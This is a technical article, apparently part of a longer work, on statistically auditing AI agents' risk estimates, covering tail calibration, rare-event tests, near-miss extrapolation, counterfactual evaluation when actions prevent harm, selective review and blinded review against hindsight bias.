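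Weighting doesn't necessarily make a fault easier to detect. Lerch and colleagues also compared the true distribution, which was normal, with a heavier-tailed alternative. When the weights covered only the far tail, tests based on the plain log score detected the difference much more often than tests based on weighted scores. This is because the log score is linked to the likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two fully specified distributions is more powerful than one based on that ratio. The argument is weaker when neither forecast is true, as is usual in an audit.

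A more basic limit applies to every proper scoring rule. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast can have a completely wrong tail and still have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. They mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution F into the true distribution G. If S(A, B) is the expected score of forecast A when B is true, the mixture's excess score is at most

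λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The bracketed term doesn't depend on λ, so the excess goes to zero as λ does. But for any λ above zero, the heavier tail dominates the mixture at extreme enough values.

For example, suppose the true probability of damage greater than t is e^(−t). A forecaster uses the true distribution but mixes in, with a weight of one in a million, a second distribution in which that probability is 1/(1 + t)². At t = 30 the forecast probability is about 11,000 times too high, yet the forecaster's expected CRPS is worse by less than a trillionth. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together doesn't help either.

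The theorem concerns how a tail behaves in the limit, and many questions in an audit are less extreme. A proper score can still compare forecasts of a fixed high quantile, such as the impact speed that only 1% of collisions exceed. No proper score exists for the average speed of collisions beyond that quantile alone, but one does exist for the average and the quantile together. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024) extend this pairing to a wider family of tail measures in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*. An audit can also still detect a wrong yes/no estimate, because the expected log scores of 0.0005 and 0.002 differ by a fixed amount on every pass, and enough passes will reveal the difference.

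### Occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly instead of scoring it. Their definition of tail calibration has two conditions, which should hold as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome. With Y for the outcome, the occurrence ratio should approach 1:

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1.

The ratio divides how often outcomes exceed a threshold t by the average forecast probability that they will. To estimate it, the auditor divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio of 4 means outcomes above t happen four times as often as forecast.

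The other condition concerns how severe the extreme outcomes are. For each outcome above the threshold, the auditor calculates

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast above t. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of more than 15 mm of rain and a 3% chance of more than 25 mm, and exactly 25 mm falls. Then Z = (0.97 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.9, so the rainfall was at the 90th percentile of what the forecast allowed for, given more than 15 mm. If the forecasts are right about severity, the values of Z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, extreme events are worse than forecast.

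A forecaster can satisfy either condition alone and still be badly wrong. One who gives every severe outcome a quarter of its true probability has the right distribution of severity but an occurrence ratio of 4. The "misinformed forecaster" described by Allen and colleagues has an occurrence ratio of exactly 1 but the wrong distribution of severity. In their example, the typical size of the outcome varies at random from day to day, and the forecaster replaces each day's true value with one drawn independently from the same distribution. The forecast probabilities are therefore right on average at every threshold. But extreme outcomes mostly happen on days when the typical size is large, and on those days the forecaster is usually using a more ordinary value. As the threshold rises, almost every extreme outcome lands at the very top of the forecast range.

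The researchers applied both checks to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared a leading weather model with two statistical corrections of it, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows for heavier tails. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better and would have passed standard checks. But its tail was much too light, which made it unreliable for heavy rain, and the extreme value version was far better in the tail.

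Even that version didn't pass every formal test. At 10 mm, a test of severity gave a p-value of 0.01, and at 15 mm, a test of occurrence gave 0.04. The tests assume independent cases, which is doubtful when one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day. Still, every other method failed both tests at these thresholds, with p-values of practically zero. AI weather researchers now use the same two checks. For instance, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) applies them to record heat.

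### What it costs to train for the tail

Developers can try to improve tail calibration during training. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training of three kinds of model that forecast wind speed at 124 British stations. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about one observation in 40, as extreme. In the simplest model, the penalty improved tail calibration by 65% but made overall calibration 187% worse and the CRPS 4.8% worse. The 187% is large because the model was well calibrated overall to begin with; in absolute terms, tail calibration improved by more than overall calibration worsened.

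The trade-off depends on the model and the method. Training one type of neural network with a weighted scoring rule improved its average tail calibration by 49% and its overall calibration by 10%, while worsening its CRPS by only 0.1%. The direct penalty improved that network's average tail calibration by only 2%.

Before adding any penalty, the researchers had trained two kinds of neural network 100 times each on the same data, varying only the randomness in training. The CRPS hardly varied between runs, but tail calibration varied widely, and for one kind of network it ranged from reasonably good to severely wrong. An auditor therefore can't assume that the result of a tail test on one version holds for another version trained the same way.

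Developers can also correct a finished model. Shahroudi and Kull's method uses held-out cases to adjust the forecasts at and above a chosen threshold, with one correction for occurrence and another for severity. On eight standard datasets, it reduced average tail miscalibration from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points, while ordinary recalibration reduced it to 16.5. But when their simulations contained very few cases above the threshold, the corrections could make calibration worse, which is also a risk for a developer who recalibrates a braking system on three or four emergencies.

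### How many passes an auditor needs

A yes/no estimate has no severity to check, so the auditor's task is to compare the number of events with the number predicted. In n independent passes with a small probability p each, the number of events approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = np:

P(k events) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

In 5,000 passes, the robotaxi's estimate of 0.0005 predicts 2.5 pedestrians stepping out, and the auditor's estimate of 0.002 predicts 10. Suppose the auditor decides beforehand to reject the robotaxi's estimate if six or more step out. If that estimate is right, the test gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If 0.002 is right, the auditor correctly rejects the robotaxi's estimate 93% of the time, which is the power of the test. The table shows how these two rates change with the probabilities and the number of passes.

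| Agent's estimate | Rival estimate | Passes | Events predicted by each | Reject at | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.5 and 2 | 3 | 1% | 32% |
| 0.0005 | 0.002 | 5,000 | 2.5 and 10 | 6 | 4% | 93% |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 30,000 | 15 and 30 | 23 | 3% | 92% |
| 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 50,000 | 2.5 and 10 | 6 | 4% | 93% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 2,500,000 | 2.5 and 10 | 6 | 4% | 93% |

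The test's power depends on the expected number of events, so a danger ten times rarer takes ten times as many passes to test. Smaller errors also take more passes to detect. Detecting a twofold underestimate, which would put the true probability at the robotaxi's action threshold of 0.001, takes about six times as many passes as detecting a fourfold one.

Rejecting an estimate doesn't precisely establish the size of its error. If the auditor counts ten pedestrians in 5,000 passes, the occurrence ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 7.4. An uneventful record needs similar caution, because showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 passes in a row without a pedestrian. Even if the true probability is 0.0005, the chance of such a run is only 22%.

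All of this assumes that the passes are comparable, and the need for a large sample encourages auditors to include passes that aren't. In the earlier example, the frequency was 0.002 outside schools at drop-off time and about 0.00033 elsewhere. Suppose the disputed pass was outside a school at drop-off time. If half of the 5,000 passes come from other streets, the expected number of events falls from 10 to 5.8 and the test's power falls from 93% to 53%. If the auditor takes all passes as they come, the expected number is 2.5, the same as the robotaxi's estimate predicts, and the test will fail to reject the estimate about 96% of the time. Only a tenth of all passes are outside schools at drop-off time, so an auditor who uses only those must wait for 50,000 passes overall to collect 5,000. A software update also restarts the count, unless the auditor can run the new version on old sensor recordings.

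Clustered events cause false alarms here too. If a broken crossing signal makes pedestrians step out on three passes at a time, the average number of events can still be 2.5, but two such episodes are enough to reach six, so the false-alarm rate rises from 4% to about 20%.

When estimates vary from pass to pass, the auditor also groups the passes by estimate and checks each group, because comparing totals would not catch an agent that shuffled its estimates at random among the passes. *Beyond the Cube* (2026), which tests methods for predicting collisions between pieces of space debris, does this on a logarithmic scale because the errors are multiplicative, and fits a line relating the logarithms of the predicted and observed frequencies. A slope of 1 means that the methods are wrong by the same factor at every level of risk. An agent whose estimates are all four times too low would therefore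 also have a slope of 1, so the auditor has to check the line's intercept as well. The study separately reports the share of actual collisions for which a method had estimated a risk of exactly zero.

### Calibration of driving software

There is little published evidence on whether driving software's risk estimates are calibrated. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of software that predicts how other road users will move, finds that calibration has received far less attention than methods for producing uncertainty estimates. It concludes that current systems often overstate their uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in novel or interactive ones, where emergencies are likely to arise.

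Researchers can reduce such errors when they measure them. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, changed the training of several predictors so that their stated confidence levels better matched real movements, which improved the routes of a planner that used them. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), models estimated from camera images the chance that small or simulated vehicles would stay safe. Before recalibration, the models were typically overconfident when they gave a probability above 50%. Neither result shows that an estimate as small as one in two thousand is accurate.

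Some evaluations cannot detect when every estimate is too high or too low by the same factor. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores risk estimators by how well they rank dangerous plans above safe ones. Ranking is useful for deciding which scenes to review, but dividing every estimate by four would not change the ranking or the score.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) provides a more direct test. It systematically compares predicted and actual collision rates while a planner is in control, which the researchers write had been missing from the literature. They simulated a small robot travelling along a corridor among pedestrians. At each time step, the planner estimated the probability of a collision at the next one, and the researchers recorded whether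 the robot came within 0.8 metres of anyone, which they counted as a collision. They deliberately made the planner's uncertainty about the robot's position and the pedestrians' movements either too small or too large. The results below are from the most crowded scene.

| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted collision risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
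|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% |

When both uncertainties were too small, collisions were more than 50 times as frequent as predicted. Exaggerating uncertainty can make a planner less cautious. Exaggerating both kinds roughly halved the predicted risk compared with exaggerating only the uncertainty about pedestrians, and the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to "probability dilution". When the planner spreads each pedestrian's possible positions over a wide area, the probability that anyone is in the robot's immediate path becomes small. A low risk estimate can therefore result from high uncertainty about where people are.

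Predicted risk was below the observed rate in all 12 combinations of crowding and settings. The experiment also shows how insensitive the Brier score is. Between the first two rows of the table, the Brier score improved by about a quarter, from 0.047 to 0.035, while the log score improved eightfold, from 1.04 to 0.13. The researchers deliberately introduced the faults behind these figures in a robot far simpler than a car, so the results show how estimates can fail but don't measure how wrong a robotaxi's estimates are.

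### From near misses to crashes

When harmful events are too rare to count, near misses offer more data. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Counting the times it falls below two seconds gives a rate of near misses, but not the probability of a crash. Researchers try to estimate that probability with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations. They fit a curve to the near misses and extend it to a time of zero.

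*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes how Anis and colleagues used data from self-driving cars' sensors to estimate crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis and Zhou (2025) extended the approach to whole road corridors and added near misses with roadside structures.

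The standard curve for observations beyond a high threshold is the generalised Pareto distribution. With a threshold of two seconds, it gives

P(crash) = P(near miss) × (1 + 2ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale in seconds and ξ describes the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the last factor becomes e^(−2/σ), and if 1 + 2ξ/σ is zero or less, the curve ends before it reaches a crash. Suppose that 2.7% of passes are near misses and σ is 0.5 seconds. The answer then depends heavily on ξ:

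| Shape ξ | Estimated crash probability per pass |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.00016 |
| 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| 0.2 | 0.0014 |

About 135 of 5,000 passes would be near misses, enough to estimate ξ with a standard error of roughly 0.09. With that much data, an auditor could not rule out a ξ of either −0.1 or 0.1, and the crash probabilities for those two values differ almost sixfold. The method gives a more precise estimate from 5,000 passes than counting crashes would, but much of the extra precision comes from assuming a particular curve.

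That curve is justified only if the tail approaches a generalised Pareto shape, which Allen and colleagues describe as a standard assumption in extreme value theory, and if two seconds is far enough into the tail for that shape to apply. The near misses should also be roughly independent and come from stable conditions. Using separate models for different roads or times of day can relax the need for stable conditions, but leaves fewer near misses for each model.

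The hardest assumption to defend is that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. Late braking behind other cars may produce a smooth range of times to collision, from comfortable to fatal. But a child who runs out from behind a parked car, as in Santa Monica, may cause no measurable conflict until a second before impact. If most serious crashes happen like that, a curve fitted to ordinary near misses estimates the risk of a different kind of crash. The robotaxi's own braking also affects how close each near miss came, so the same streets will appear safer for a fleet that brakes well.

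An auditor can test part of the extrapolation by fitting the curve to times below two seconds and checking how many fall below one second. In the example, ξ = 0 predicts 18 of the 135 near misses, ξ = 0.2 predicts 25 and ξ = −0.2 predicts 10 or 11. If the actual count is far from the fitted curve's prediction, that would be a reason to reject the curve. A close match would support the curve only down to one second, so the auditor would still need crash records to check the rest.

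## Reviewing logs when the agent's action changed the outcome

Crash records omit the crashes an agent prevented. An agent that estimates a high risk and acts on it may prevent the harm, and its log then looks like a log of false alarms.

Suppose a medical agent estimates that 100 patients have, on average, a 30% chance of deteriorating overnight if no doctor sees them, and it calls a doctor to each one. None of them deteriorates. If a doctor's visit always prevents deterioration, the log would look the same whether none, 30 or all of the patients would have deteriorated without one.

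Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Let T be 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't. Each case has two potential outcomes, Y¹ if the agent acts and Y⁰ if it doesn't, and each equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The log records only

Y = T·Y¹ + (1 − T)·Y⁰.

The agent's estimate is about Y⁰, the outcome if it does nothing. The agent acted in all 100 cases (T = 1), so the log contains only values of Y¹, the outcome if it acts.

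The log does provide evidence about the estimate and the effect of the doctor's visits taken together. If we treat the patients as alike, the chance that all 100 stay well is (1 − r(1 − e))¹⁰⁰, where r is the probability that a patient deteriorates without a visit and e is the share of deteriorations that visits prevent. With r at 0.3, that chance is about 5% if visits prevent 90% of deteriorations, and practically zero if they prevent none. The absence of deteriorations therefore counts against the 30% estimate unless visits prevent at least 90% of them. If visits might prevent all of them, the log is consistent with any r from 0 to 1.

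### Models that spoil their own evaluation

Medical researchers have studied this problem in models that predict which patients will get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk, and more effective treatment makes this apparent error larger.

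Acting on an estimate can also make it come true. In another of their examples, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, a retrained model puts the chance at 0%. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would have no reason to think the original estimate was too low, even if ECMO would have saved many of these patients.

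In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured the distortion in simulations where a model's true accuracy never changed. When the model's alerts raised the share of patients receiving an intervention by 16 percentage points, estimates of its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flagged) from the recorded outcomes were off by about 40%. Estimates of its positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that were real) were off by about 65%.

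In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) found that the distortion can reverse the ranking of two models. They used records of more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The models estimated the probability that somebody would report the same child again within six months. One model was trained on all the calls, including those where an investigation may have reduced the risk. The other was trained only on calls that nobody investigated, so it estimated the risk without an investigation.

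The first model looked well calibrated against the recorded outcomes, and the second seemed to overestimate risk. After Coston and colleagues corrected for the effect of investigations, the second was well calibrated and the first underestimated risk. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so they also checked the models against later decisions by social workers. If the county had investigated the half of calls that the first model rated riskiest, it would have missed nearly 50% of the children whom social workers later removed from their homes. With the second model, it would have missed 27%.

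Some of the record remains usable. Ansari and colleagues show that if a model influences clinicians only through its alerts, it doesn't affect the outcomes of patients without an alert. An auditor can therefore still catch an agent that waited when it should have acted. Prevented harm mainly makes high estimates hard to check, so the auditor can't easily tell needless caution from caution that saved somebody.

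### Scoring an event the action cannot change

The simplest remedy is to test the estimate against an event that the agent's action doesn't affect. The robotaxi's p is the probability that a pedestrian steps out, and its cameras can record whether one does even if the car has slowed. Similarly, if an agent estimates the probability of a bloodstream infection, auditors can check the estimate against a blood sample taken before the patient received any antibiotics.

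The auditor has to check that the action doesn't affect how often the event happens. A pedestrian may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so slowing could raise the count. The remedy also tests only part of the risk. The earlier example assumed that a robotaxi keeping its speed hits everyone who steps out, but a real estimate of collision risk also includes the chance that the pedestrian or the car avoids the impact, which counting pedestrians doesn't measure. For a prediction such as "this patient will deteriorate without a doctor", there may be no suitable event to count.

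### Reweighting the cases in which the agent did not act

If the agent sometimes left similar cases alone, reviewers can use those cases in place of the ones it acted on. Suppose a medical agent handles 200 patients on a ward where a doctor isn't always free.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 100 | 100 |
| Agent's estimate of deterioration without a doctor | 50% | 10% |
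| Saw a doctor | 80 | 20 |
| Deteriorated after seeing a doctor | 3 | 0 |
| Did not see a doctor | 20 | 80 |
| Deteriorated without seeing a doctor | 10 | 8 |

The agent's average estimate is 30%, but only 21 of the 200 patients (10.5%) deteriorated, so the agent appears to have overestimated the risk almost threefold. Among the 100 patients who saw no doctor, 18 deteriorated. That rate is still too low for a fair comparison with the agent's average estimate, because most of those patients were young.

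Inverse propensity weighting corrects for the difference. Only one in five older patients went without a doctor, so each of them represents five older patients. Four in five younger patients went without, so each represents 1.25. The corrected rate is (10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25)/200 = 30%, which matches the agent's average. In general, with π(X) for the probability that the agent acts on a case with features X, the estimate is

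(1/n) Σ (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − π(Xᵢ)).

The result depends heavily on the 20 older patients who saw no doctor, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 41%.

The doubly robust version, which Coston and colleagues recommend, adds a second model, s(X), of the risk without action:

(1/n) Σ [s(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − s(Xᵢ)) / (1 − π(Xᵢ))].

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction for every patient, then uses the untreated patients to correct the model's errors. It works if either the model or the weights are right. Suppose the model, s, gives older patients 40% instead of the correct 50%, and younger ones the correct 10%, for an average of 25%. Among the 20 untreated older patients, s predicts 8 deteriorations, but there were 10. Weighting the difference by five adds 10 deteriorations in 200 patients, or 5 percentage points, so the estimate is again 30%. Now suppose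 s is right, but the auditor ignores age and gives every untreated patient a weight of 2. Weighting alone gives 18%, while the doubly robust estimate is still 30% because s leaves no errors to weight.

The model s must be independent of the estimate under audit. When the agent acted on every case, the correction disappears and the formula returns the average of s. An auditor who used the agent's own estimates as s would then find them perfectly calibrated.

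Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so the auditor should apply the correction separately to each range of estimates. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) derives a weighted calibration curve that does this, and *Prediction under interventions* (2023) does something similar by sorting predictions into groups, for example ten of equal size. On the ward, the agent passes in both age groups, since 10 of 20 and 8 of 80 match its estimates of 50% and 10%.

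These corrections depend on three assumptions. First, acting on one case must not affect another. This assumption would fail on the ward if calling a doctor to one bed left another patient without a doctor. Second, the features X must include everything that influences both the action and the outcome. Third, every kind of case must have some chance of not receiving the action, which statisticians call positivity.

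Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated what happens when these assumptions fail. Half of their simulated patients received a treatment that halved the odds of harm, and sicker patients were more likely to receive it. They tested a risk model that was correct for untreated patients. The ratio of observed to expected harms was 0.76 when they ignored treatment and 1.00 after weighting. When the records lacked a strong risk factor, weighting gave a ratio of 0.38, which was worse than ignoring treatment.

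An auditor of an AI agent may have an advantage over someone who studies doctors, because a doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and never write it down. If an agent's log contains every input it received, nothing else can have influenced its choice, and the auditor can calculate π by running the software again. That advantage disappears if a person can override the agent, or if the action depends on something outside the log, such as whether a doctor is free. The ward example works only if doctors were no busier on nights when patients were sicker.

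### Why emergencies rarely leave comparable cases

Emergencies usually violate positivity, because a well-designed agent acts whenever its estimate exceeds the action threshold, which leaves no cases with high estimates in which it did nothing. Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated a rule close to this, under which nearly every patient with a risk above 18% received treatment. By their formula, a patient with a 30% risk had about a 1 in 160,000 chance of going untreated, so one untreated patient at that risk would represent about 160,000 patients. The weighted ratio of observed to expected harms still averaged 0.98, but its standard deviation across simulated datasets was 0.44, compared with 0.13 when treatment depended less strictly on risk. An auditor has only one dataset, and its ratio could be far from the average.

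The auditor could restore positivity, meaning a nonzero chance of each action, by randomly preventing the agent from acting on its estimate. Suppose the robotaxi estimates a 0.01 probability of a pedestrian on some passes, ten times its threshold for slowing down. To test that estimate, the robotaxi would have to keep its speed on about 1,000 such passes to encounter ten pedestrians, and in the example it would hit all ten.

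Random withholding adds less expected loss near the threshold. At an estimate of 0.0011, keeping speed has an expected loss of 1.1C and slowing has a loss of C, so by the robotaxi's own figures each experiment adds only 0.1C. But the auditor doubts those figures, and the pedestrian bearing the risk has not agreed to take part. In medicine, Ansari and colleagues note that withholding a model's output from randomly chosen patients amounts to a permanent trial, and that it may endanger patients once clinicians rely on the model. Trials that assign the model to some hospital units and not others can measure whether it helps, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

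Sometimes comparable cases arise without anyone arranging them. An earlier software version may have had a higher threshold for acting, or another company's cars may pass the same queue without slowing. These cases are useful as long as the reason for not acting is unrelated to the danger.

### Bounds and outside knowledge

When comparable cases are missing, the auditor can still calculate a range. The probability of harm without action is

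P(Y⁰ = 1) = P(Y = 1, T = 0) + P(T = 1) × P(Y⁰ = 1 | T = 1).

The log contains every term except the last, which must lie between 0 and 1. On the ward, if the auditor doesn't assume that the untreated patients are representative of the others, the 18 who deteriorated without a doctor give a lower bound of 18/200, or 9%, on the share of all patients who would deteriorate without one. Adding all 100 patients who saw a doctor gives an upper bound of 118/200, or 59%. The width of the range always equals the share of cases in which the agent acted. It acted in all 100 cases at the start of this section, so the range there is 0 to 100%.

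Assumptions can narrow the range. If a doctor's visit never causes a deterioration, the three patients who deteriorated despite a visit would have done so anyway, which raises the lower bound to 10.5%. If trials show that visits prevent between 80% and 95% of deteriorations, then between 15 and 60 of the visited patients would have deteriorated without a visit, and the range becomes 16.5% to 39%, ignoring sampling error. That range includes the agent's average estimate of 30% and excludes 10.5%, the rate the raw log suggested.

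Ansari and colleagues use knowledge of the intervention's effect to recover a single figure. Let Δ be the change that the model causes in the overall rate of harm, which is negative if it prevents harm. They calculate Δ as the effect of the intervention on those who receive it, multiplied by the share who receive it, minus the same product from before the model's introduction. The risk that flagged patients would have faced without the model is then

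P(harm | alert) − Δ / P(alert).

Suppose the 100 patients at the start came from a hospital of 1,000, nobody received such visits before the agent arrived, and visits lower the risk of those who receive them by 30 percentage points. Then Δ is −0.03, and the risk without the agent is 0 + 0.03/0.1 = 30%. The corrected figures closely tracked the true ones in the researchers' simulations, but in this example the result equals the effect the auditor assumed. An assumed effect of 10 points, perhaps measured in a trial of healthier patients, would give a risk of 10% and make the agent's estimates look three times too high.

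### Probing the agent and spot-checking its decisions

Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't fill these gaps. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose adding a limited number of test runs, or probes, aimed at what the logs lack. Their method estimates how an agent would perform on average from logs that another agent or human drivers produced. For each combination of a situation s and an action a, let d(s,a) be its share of the audited agent's behaviour and q(s,a) its share of the auditor's data. The probes aim to minimise

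Σ d(s,a)² / q(s,a).

A combination that makes up 20% of the agent's behaviour but 1% of the data adds 4 to this sum, compared with 0.2 if the shares matched. If the data lack it entirely, the sum is infinite. The method runs some probes, then uses the results to update its model of how situations develop and to choose the next probes. It uses only sequences of actions that could lead to the missing situations.

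In a driving test, the logs came from human drivers in Waymo's public dataset, and the audited agent was a trained driving program. With 1,000 logged runs and 50 probes, the typical error in the agent's estimated safety score was 0.011. The error was 0.023 when the auditor instead used the 50 extra runs to let the agent drive, and 0.038 with logs alone. The method had the lowest error in six of seven such comparisons.

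Li, Bi and Ding assume that the auditor knows how likely the agent is to choose each action, and that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. Their method measures average performance, and they leave probes for the worst outcomes to future work. To test a risk estimate, an auditor could apply the method to a version of the agent with its protective action disabled and count the harms. Their average frequency is P(Y⁰ = 1), the probability of harm without the protective action. On a public road, this would mean preventing the agent from braking. Li, Bi and Ding ran their driving probes in a simulator, which can show what would have happened without hurting anyone, if its simulated road users behave realistically.

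Selective auditing is a way to choose which of an agent's decisions an expert reviews. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that guarantee a limit on the share of errors that escape review. In the simplest method, the expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and a random fraction γ of the rest. If γ is 5%, an error found in one of these random checks counts as 20 errors, as in propensity weighting, and the threshold rises sharply so that the expert reviews more. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Reviewing decisions at random is easier to defend than randomly stopping the agent from acting, because review lets the agent act in every case.

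If α is the target share of missed errors, η the step size for moving the threshold and n the expected number of errors, the actual share differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n.

The guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are. With η at 0.01 and γ at 0.05, the limit after n errors is 120/n. That is 1 percentage point after 12,000 errors, but 100 points after 120 errors, which guarantees nothing. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits missed errors as a share of all decisions. An auditor has to set that limit carefully, because an agent that makes a dangerous error once in 2,000 decisions would meet a 1% limit without any review.

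They tested their methods on tasks where errors were common. One task was screening AI responses to harmful requests, where each unsafe response counted as an error. Human annotators had rated 30% of the responses unsafe in one dataset and 21% in the other. The share of missed errors was generally close to the target, though two of the three methods slightly exceeded it on one of the screening datasets. The guarantee also assumes that the expert always recognises an error. An expert who reviews a braking event can't see whether anyone would have been hurt without the braking, and may judge the decision by what happened afterwards.

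### What knowing the outcome does to reviewers

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group wasn't told how it ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as fact: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All the students then judged how probable each ending had been, given the events beforehand. Students told no ending gave a British victory 34% on average, while those told that the British won gave it 57%. In follow-up experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect persisted.

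This is hindsight bias. Fischhoff's result corresponds to a 2.6-fold increase in the odds. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to rare dangers, but if it did, a reviewer who would have estimated the robotaxi's risk at 0.0005 before a crash would estimate it at 0.0013 afterward, which is above the threshold of 0.001.

Outcome bias affects how people judge the decision itself. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments in which students rated decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a surgeon operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Some students read that the man survived and others that he died. Across the experiments, students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker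 had. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still depended on the outcomes.

AI reviewers could have the same weakness, though there seems to be no direct test of whether they judge an identical decision more harshly after a bad outcome. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares a model's estimates with and without the true value in view, and counts a shift towards the truth as hindsight bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) provides clearer evidence of a related problem, that information about an earlier evaluation can sway AI judges. The study tested remedies on one model and task, where neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

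An auditor could measure outcome bias by giving an AI reviewer the same log in two separate conversations, with a good ending in one and a bad ending in the other. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao et al., 2026) uses a similar design, varying the recorded outcomes of past cases independently of their facts. A well-publicised crash is harder to test this way, because the model's training data may include how it ended.

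### A blinded review

In both Fischhoff's and Baron and Hershey's experiments, people failed to set the outcome aside even when they tried to or thought they should. A fair review therefore has to withhold the outcome until reviewers have committed themselves:

1. Someone who will not judge the case cuts the log off at the moment of decision and removes anything that hints at the ending, including the agent's later actions.
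2. That person mixes the case with similar uneventful ones, since reviewers who receive a single log will guess that something went wrong. Reviewers don't learn how many of the cases ended badly. One crash among 20 cases is a rate of 5%, a hundred times the robotaxi's estimate, and could pull their answers upwards.
3. Each reviewer sees only the information the agent had, and independently records a probability, a range and the action they would have taken.
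4. Reviewers then see the agent's estimate and explain any disagreement. Showing it earlier could anchor them.
5. Only then do they learn the outcome. They may add comments, but their original figures stand.

The outcome is still evidence, and the auditor can calculate how much it should change their confidence in an estimate. Suppose reviewers find 0.002 and 0.0005 equally credible as the probability that a pedestrian steps out. If one does, their confidence in the higher figure should rise only to 80%, using the likelihood ratio described earlier.

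Reviewers who don't know the outcome can still be bad at estimating small probabilities, so the auditor should test them on seed questions and include some duplicate cases to check their consistency. Reviewers also need all the information the agent had. Without it, a bad outcome might be legitimate evidence that the agent ignored something they couldn't see, and hiding the outcome would deprive them of that evidence.

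### What the log has to contain

A blinded review is possible only if the agent recorded enough information when it made the decision. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, is one of the more specific logging rules. The table compares the event log it specifies with what an audit needs.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it | Required by Regulation No. 157? |
|---|---|---|
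| Inputs, as the agent received them | To show reviewers what the agent could have known | No |
| Risk estimate, with the event and time span it covers | To compare with reviewers' figures and later outcomes | No |
| Alternatives considered, with the predicted result of each | To establish what "not acting" would have meant | No |
| Action threshold and the costs behind it | To separate a wrong estimate from a wrong weighing of harms | No |
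| Probability of choosing each action | To calculate propensity weights | No |
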